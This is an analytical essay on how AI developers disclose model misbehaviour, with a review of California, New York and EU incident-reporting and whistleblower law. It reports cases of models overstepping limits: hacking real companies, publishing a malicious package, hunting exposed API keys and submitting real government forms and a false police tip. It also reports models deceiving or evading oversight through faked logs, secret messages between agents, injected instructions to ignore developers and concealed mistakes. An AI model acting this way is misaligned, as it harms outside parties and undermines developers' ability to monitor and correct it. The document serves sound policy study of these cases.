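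OpenAI's distinction is reasonable up to a point. Nobody has reported serious harm from the posts, whereas other agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the wiki belonged to someone else, and a moderator had to clean it up. The agents posting there were also sharing ways past OpenAI's controls, a few weeks before the other agents got past them and reached Hugging Face. OpenAI now says that misalignment has started to cause "new types of real-world impact".

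The chance of exposure could also explain why OpenAI treated the two cases differently. By the time OpenAI connected its models to the breach, Hugging Face had announced a security incident and found the address of OpenAI's server. Outsiders were almost certain to find out, and when exposure is that likely, disclosure costs less than silence in the model above (100 versus 180). Staying silent about a dormant wiki with one watchful moderator must have looked much safer. Both explanations predict what OpenAI did, so the two cases can't show which mattered more, but internal messages about the wiki from June and July might.

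OpenAI told a reporter that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company said it couldn't respond to the claims before publication because Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it the findings. Gizmodo found this unconvincing because two anonymous sources had told Reuters that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI already knew about the incident even though it hadn't seen the findings.

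Neither side has published a document that would settle whether the lawyers discouraged anyone. The denial covers only investigating the incident. It does not address whether lawyers advised against announcing it, which would be more ordinary advice for a company already facing questions about Hugging Face. The difference matters for safety because a company that investigates and says nothing can still fix its own systems, while one that avoids investigating may not learn what needs fixing.

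OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. However, it had signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators. But The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI published a procedure for such cases on 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks.

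| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Later, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can escalate it to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them. OpenAI says its procedure favours transparency even when an incident's importance is unclear.

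The procedure gives a case a route to publication even if it doesn't count as a security incident, which the wiki incident lacked. The company still has discretion over labels, because reviewers decide whether a case is misalignment and which track it belongs on. The slowest track, which has no deadline, is for cases that involve other organizations, where outsiders have the most need to know. The wiki incident involved a third party, so it might well have gone on that track. Some of the delay is justified, because an affected company may need time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it.

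Appeals also end with senior leaders, who have the most to lose from bad publicity. According to Reuters' sources, leaders already knew about the wiki, so an employee who escalated that case would have told them nothing new.

The right to flag cases could have a larger effect by increasing the number of people who know about each one. Suppose each person who knows of a hidden incident has a 5% chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others. If *k* people know, the chance of exposure is

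$$e = 1 - 0.95^k$$

The chance of a leak passes one half when 14 people know, and disclosure then becomes the cheaper choice in the earlier example. If employees become more afraid and each person's chance of leaking falls to 2%, it takes 35 people. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the error climate inside a company can affect what it tells the public. The three safety researchers were dismissed about two weeks after OpenAI announced the procedure. If the dismissals made other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders, they also weakened one of the company's incentives to disclose.

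### The six incidents

OpenAI released six reports with the procedure. In three of them, as Fried and Sabin describe them, the behaviour stayed inside the company's systems:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, made up missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
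- Models used OpenAI's internal software server as a message board, behaviour already familiar from the Hugging Face breach.

In the other three, models used public websites:

- A model searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and tried to use disposable email addresses. It still couldn't get the earnings data it wanted, so it invented some.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January, to get citations or image-search results.
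- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes these as behaviours the company had observed in the previous six months, but the earliest upload was in October, about 11 months before the announcement. If both dates are right, OpenAI did not notice that upload for at least four months. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing it sooner.

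Most of these cases would count as near misses under many definitions, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been about to reveal them. Under the reputational model, OpenAI would have stayed silent, so it must have seen some other advantage in publishing. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and hoped the reports would inform shared standards and regulations. This reason is public-spirited but also commercial, because the company that writes the first procedure has a good chance of shaping the rules that follow.

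The timing probably also helped. After the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, most people who followed AI already believed that OpenAI's models misbehaved, so six more examples would have changed fewer minds than a first one. Outsiders had probably become more suspicious of silence, and that suspicion moves a company down the table of thresholds.

### How OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search

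OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the review to OpenAI's announcement. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in which a model got into a real organization's systems.

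In all three, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
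- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Claude used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

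The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone reading a few hundred random transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed anything. Without the review, the incidents would probably have stayed unknown for much longer, perhaps permanently.

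Anthropic's review is unusually direct evidence that one company's disclosure can lead another to search for incidents. Anthropic said the disclosure prompted its review, and the timing is consistent with that. It had reasons to present the review as quick and voluntary, but it is hard to think of another event that would have led to such a large search in the same week. Anthropic also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, though one company's response does not establish how many would do so.

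This disclosure is harder to explain by reputation alone, because the victims had not detected the intrusions. One explanation is that Anthropic had already told Irregular and tried to reach all three victims by 27 July, three days before it published. Once other organizations know about an incident, a company no longer controls whether it becomes public. A developer that feels obliged to warn victims therefore has much less to gain from withholding the incident from the public. Anthropic may also have thought that disclosure was right, or that its commercial reputation for safety would suffer badly if someone else reported the incident first.

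Disclosing after OpenAI had some advantages for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose that its technology had carried out real-world hacks, which made the problem look shared. Anthropic could also explain how its case differed from OpenAI's. It had found the incidents through its own review, and its models had used an open connection instead of exploiting an unknown flaw to escape.

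In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that surrounds a model during a test. If that was right, the repair would be cheaper than retraining the models. But a later assessment by Anthropic identified two recurring alignment problems. Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company called these problems more serious than the similar behaviour in its earlier system cards.

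If Anthropic had sorted cases by the distinction OpenAI used, the label it chose in July could have determined whether anyone outside the company heard about the incidents. Anthropic announced them before it had finished working out what kind they were, so its first, mistaken diagnosis did less damage. OpenAI's option to give an initial notice before an investigation ends would also let it disclose incidents before it has finished classifying them.

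### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic built a tool that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic also continued its search for incidents on a much larger scale, bringing the total to four, all in tests built by the same partner.

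On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, in tests and in internal use.

In one test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way. It sent one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered, and it said the model had not compromised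 its systems.

In July another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The authorities and Anthropic both confirmed this, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

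Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and Anthropic, not the police, identified the tip as its model's work. The recipients would have had difficulty recognizing the model's involvement, because police also get false tips from people and an incomplete visa application does not look like the product of an AI test. As with the three hacked companies, the developer's own logs were the only realistic way to find out, so it matters a great deal how quickly the developer searches them.

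The dates separate slow detection from slow disclosure.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the German wiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | July | Late September | 9 October |

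Anthropic published the July incidents about a week after finding them, and the police tip probably no more than three weeks after finding it. Most of the delay that the police complained about came before anyone at the company knew. OpenAI seems to have noticed the wiki incident within a month but published nothing about it for another two and a half months. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have put pressure on OpenAI in the wiki case, but very little on Anthropic in the police case, where the company needed to check its logs sooner.

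If someone had noticed the first visa application in May, Anthropic could have fixed the test before August and prevented the other 19. The July review missed that application, presumably because it covered cybersecurity tests and looked for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. A model filling in web forms fell into another category, as OpenAI's wiki posts had.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat, but it may also make the tests less realistic, so failures that depend on real websites could first appear when customers use the model.

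### What disclosure cost and what it gained

OpenAI has faced the most official attention. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't account for all of this, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and investigators would probably have reached OpenAI without an announcement. The disclosure may have led investigators to start sooner and given them more material.

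The October report is a clearer case, because without it the public might never have heard of the visa forms or the false tip. The police criticized Anthropic, and the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. That demand applies to every developer, including any that has kept quiet about similar failures. A company that discloses therefore faces the embarrassment alone, while its competitors share the new obligations. It may still prefer that to being the only company that discloses.

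A candid report also creates legal risk. Hoefer points out that the details most useful for preventing the next incident, such as when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. A company can limit the risk by publishing less detail, so disclosures could become more frequent but less useful.

The benefits of disclosure are harder to measure. Anthropic's July report let the company explain the incidents in its own terms, and Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI for publishing an account of the Hugging Face breach. Disclosure also let other developers look for the same flaws. It is difficult to tell whether customers rewarded either company, because both were releasing new models in the same months and customers who leave rarely give just one reason.

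OpenAI's experience in September allows a rough comparison. The wiki incident and some of the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September involved similar behaviour, with agents leaving messages for each other where they shouldn't. Coverage of the wiki posts, which outsiders revealed, was about what OpenAI's leaders had known and whether lawyers had interfered, while much of the coverage of the six cases was about OpenAI's new procedure. This is what one would expect if exposed concealment does a company extra harm, like the 80 in the worked example. But the wiki incident was also larger and stranger than the six cases, and it came first, so it would have drawn some of the harsher coverage even if OpenAI had disclosed it.

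### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies also report to investors. In the United States, they must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, plus notices of certain major events. An investor might expect these filings to mention AI incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla tested this with the AI Incident Database. Of the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, they could link 307 to a listed US company. These incidents involved 21 companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of them. For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months and recorded the most specific thing it said.

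| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. For example, a carmaker might warn that automated driving carries risks whether or not one of its cars crashed that year, so investors can't tell from the warning whether there was a crash. Silence leaves investors with the same difficulty, which is why companies can stay silent without investors assuming the worst.

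The count of four is a little uncertain. An independent coder disagreed with the researchers' classification of all three cases in the legal category, and when the researchers re-examined them, they moved one, about General Motors selling data on how people drove, into the first group. This doesn't change the total of seven by much. To check for disclosures that the search had missed, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found none. They could therefore be reasonably confident that the search had missed disclosures for no more than about 7% of the remaining incidents. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

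Money and legal proceedings seem to have influenced disclosure more than the harm itself. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring cost at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Most of the other disclosed cases involved lawsuits or official investigations. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content in the sample, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with so few cases.

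The other 300 incidents were all in a public database drawn from news coverage, so leaving them out of investor reports did not hide them from outsiders. Under securities law, companies generally have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's error rarely affects the profits of a company the size of Alphabet. In some cases the company had only hosted someone else's content. The study measures how often companies repeat known incidents to investors, and its sample excludes any incident that a company successfully concealed.

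The study also excluded 243 incidents at private companies. Anthropic was still private in October 2026, when it disclosed the visa forms and the police tip and filed for a stock market listing. If the listing goes ahead and Anthropic follows the pattern of the 21 companies in the study, it will discuss the risk of its models taking unintended actions in future filings, but will describe a particular false tip only if it leads to a lawsuit or a large bill.

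## Reporting laws, safe harbours and whistleblower protection

A company that cares only about its reputation will often keep an AI failure quiet. A government can discourage this by fining companies that hide failures or by going easier on those that disclose them. It can also protect employees who report a danger their managers would rather ignore. By December 2026 several governments had applied some of these ideas to AI, but California officials had decided that the year's best-known incident fell outside the state's reporting law.

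### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the standard case for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If a company that breaks a rule has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, its expected fine is $300,000. The regulator can offer a fine of slightly less than $300,000 to any company that confesses. Confessing is then cheaper than staying silent, but breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The regulator also no longer has to track down the companies that confess.

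This argument assumes that the company knows it broke the rule. An AI developer may not know until it searches its logs, as Anthropic's reviews showed. Let *h* be the chance that the logs contain an incident, *c* the cost of searching them, *p* the chance that the regulator finds an unreported incident, *s* the fine in that case, and *f* the fine for a company that reports itself. A company that doesn't search expects to pay *hps*. One that searches and reports expects to pay *c* + *hf*. It therefore searches only if

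$$c < h(ps - f)$$

When *f* is just below *ps*, as in the original argument, the right side is close to zero and the company has no financial reason to search. If the chance of an incident is 20% and a search costs $20,000, searching saves the company money only when *f* is below $200,000. But a company that can count on a $200,000 fine has less reason to prevent incidents than one that expects to pay $300,000.

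The inequality also requires the fine to apply to the incident itself, whether or not the company knew about it. If a law fines companies only for failing to report incidents they have discovered, a company can avoid the fine by never searching for incidents.

American environmental law offers evidence on how companies respond to leniency. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of its fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Other facilities had the same offer, so leniency seems to work best on companies that already expect a regulator to look.

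Short and Toffel could count disclosures but not violations, and inspectors may visit the facilities with the most to disclose. Their later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance. This suggests the disclosures were more than a way to win favour, although the companies that chose to disclose may have been improving anyway.

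### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 came first. New York's RAISE Act originally differed considerably from it, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought key definitions into line with California's, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, which no other state requires (Dunne, 2026).

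The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
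| What triggers a report | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Closely follows California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, based on a "reasonable belief" | Act: without undue delay. Code: two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
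| Who receives it | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Is it public? | No, but the state will publish anonymized totals | No duty to publish each report | No |
| Do near misses count? | Only some cases of deception | Probably the same | Not alone, but a report on a serious incident can include data on them |
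| Does internal testing count? | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it | Reports must state whether internal use was involved | Unclear for models not yet on the market |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

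The March amendment kept New York's shorter deadline, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The difference between the states may also depend on when the clock starts. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes New York's standard as a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a firm conclusion. Neither clock would have started before Anthropic noticed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, even if the tip had been serious enough to report.

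SB 53 gives developers little financial reason to look for incidents. It sets fines of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but not for having one. It also fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, and an honest incident report could provide evidence of the breach. The law does not reduce fines for companies that come forward. All frontier model developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined.

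California also lacks the inspections that seem to have encouraged disclosure to the EPA. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the news site Mission Local.

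California's first annual report on critical safety incidents may provide better information. It is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it shows few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether few occurred, few met the legal definition, or companies did not report them all.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

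Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His conclusion is easy to understand for most of SB 53's triggers. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, which are the kinds of conduct the law lists, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

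Whether the breach met SB 53's trigger for deception is more debatable. The trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR's report on the breach, published later in August, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. At the time, they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models could exploit security flaws. SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was not designed to test whether models would mislead OpenAI.

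The developer makes the first judgement about whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but it addresses the break-in, not the deception.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. These might have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but only if the auditors had looked at internal tests as well as finished models.

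The breach changed some positions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had previously opposed SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

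OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July.

It is less clear that European law obliged OpenAI to report. The model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research that found the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. A test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but reached another company's servers could be either exempt or covered.

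The European notification also did little to help other developers. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the industry. Anthropic began its own search because OpenAI announced the breach publicly, and a confidential notice to EU regulators would not have prompted it.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

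Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed US law for Reuters in September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, and found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Other laws cover some cases. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no customer or investor was harmed.

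The White House responded quickly when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip on 9 October. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, as Hoefer describes. Until that process exists, developers have to guess whether "immediately" means reporting each suspicion within hours or waiting until they have confirmed that their model was responsible.

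The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight. A *control near miss* is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

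These definitions cover much more than California's. A control incident counts even if it affected nobody outside the company, so the unauthorized internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May would probably qualify. An engineer who found that a test agent had downloaded one harmless file could at least ask whether it was a near miss. Under the guidance, an event is not a control incident if its primary cause was an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page. This exclusion helps distinguish cases where someone tricked a model from cases where the model crossed a boundary by itself.

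Companies that follow the guidance would keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Reconstructing the agents' actions before the 7 July restart might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board. However, the guidance is voluntary, so a company under pressure could still restart early.

SB 53 offers a way to make federal standards binding. California's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet them. The office could approve the October guidance only if its reporting provisions are specific enough to count as equivalent.

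### Near misses and independent investigations

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Before the 2026 incidents, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that developers report harms and near misses to governments, independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contributed reports would receive information from the others, so that no developer could learn from its rivals' reports while hiding its own failures.

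There is a strong case for requiring companies to report near misses, because the Hugging Face breach followed several of them. The practical difficulty is deciding how many reports a company must file. Counting each of the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged as a near miss would overwhelm the regulator, but counting them all as one event would let the developer choose how much to describe. A workable rule would probably require one report per cause, with a count of how often it occurred, and faster reports for a few behaviours such as escaping a sandbox.

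Two of GovAI's other proposals would make incidents harder to hide. Better attribution would let an outsider tell which company's agent visited a website or submitted a form. This would raise *p*, the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident. Data retention rules would prevent evidence from being lost during repairs, as the agents' message board might have been if OpenAI had not kept a copy.

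GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that developers can't set the scope themselves, as OpenAI did. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work, and it is a public body with no power to regulate airlines. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that this independence makes companies more willing to cooperate. US law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use other evidence.

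CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar agency for AI, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting. Such an agency could have interviewed the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May. It would need staff who can analyse frontier models, and many people with that skill work for the developers or hope to.

### Whether safe harbours protect negligence

GovAI's most contested proposal is a trial of safe harbours, which would reduce the legal risk for companies that report early and candidly. The objection is that a company could run a reckless test, report the result and escape the consequences.

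The earlier example shows when this objection holds. Suppose that isolating tests properly costs $25,000 and cuts the chance of an incident from 30% to 20%. Searching the logs costs another $20,000 and finds any incident. If the company does not report an incident, outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it.

| Fine if others find the incident | Fine if the company reports it | The company's cheapest choice | Expected cost |
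|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | Isolate the tests but don't search | $85,000 |
| $1 million | None | Search but don't isolate the tests | $20,000 |
| $1.5 million | $300,000 | Isolate the tests and search | $105,000 |

Under full immunity, the company looks for incidents but doesn't pay to prevent them, because an incident it reports costs it nothing. In the last row, it does both, because a reported incident is still expensive and an unreported one is much more so. The figures are invented, and for a large AI developer, reputational damage could easily exceed any of these fines. But they suggest that a safe harbour should reduce penalties rather than abolish them, and that penalties for unreported incidents may also have to rise.

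A summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a similar combination, with liability protection for taking part and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. But those sanctions don't cover truthful reports of reckless conduct. Aviation's waiver excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and an AI safe harbour could exclude serious harm and known dangers that managers chose to ignore. It could also let victims still seek compensation. If OpenAI had reported promptly under a safe harbour, that shouldn't stop Hugging Face from recovering its losses.

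A law can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. For example, it could bar prosecutors from using a company's own analysis of a failure but let them obtain the original logs and emails. Engineers could then write frankly about what went wrong, and the company would still be answerable for the failure. However, lawyers would argue over which documents count as analysis, and a company might be tempted to put its most damaging facts in the protected documents.

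Wei and Heim found that systems meant to serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal. For example, a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious incidents, while another agency, with no power to punish, could collect reports of near misses, as NASA does from pilots. Regulators may also have a reason not to invite many reports, because a long list of incidents can make them look ineffective.

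### What whistleblower laws protect

Reporting duties depend partly on employees, who may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a duty. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that prevent such disclosures, which addresses part of the complaint AI company staff made in their 2024 open letter.

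If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order must also consider the chilling effect on other employees.

These protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who builds training software and happens to see an agent on a message board might not qualify. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations.

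Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, an outside evaluator, would probably not have counted as protected disclosures, whatever OpenAI's true reason for dismissing him.

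The largest gap in whistleblower protection concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. Two OpenAI employees had told executives that monitoring was inadequate, but no statute specifically required that monitoring. Without a violation to report, employees in their position would be protected under SB 53 only if they reasonably believed that the danger reached the law's catastrophic scale. Someone who feared that an agent would break into one company's servers, as later happened, might not be protected.

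A company's promises can narrow this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a broken commitment is reporting a violation of the law. If a company promised in its framework to monitor every test, a warning that some tests went unmonitored would probably count as reporting a violation. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one gives employees less to rely on.

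New York protects a wider range of whistleblower reports through an older law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about conduct they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The conduct need not be illegal, and the danger need not threaten 50 people. Reports of a risk to a company's data might still not be protected, because the danger must be to public health or safety.

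In the EU, a general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current staff, former employees and contractors, including, in limited circumstances, those who go public. The code of practice also covers dangers that may not involve breaking any law. Its signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and one of the code's examples of this is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The code counts dismissal, demotion, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as retaliation.

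Other examples in the code come close to measuring an error climate: leaders allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and staff use internal reporting channels and see appropriate action on their reports. These examples illustrate the commitment and are not separate duties, so a company could satisfy the code without meeting all of them.

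SB 53 requires more follow-up. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must also show the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report does not go to any officer or director accused in it. In the hospital surveys, perceived reporting was more strongly linked to feedback than to freedom from punishment, so the monthly update could matter as much as the ban on retaliation. But a company can comply by saying each month that it is still investigating, and an employee who receives that message several times may not bother to report the next failure.

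## Failure reporting in organizations that deploy AI

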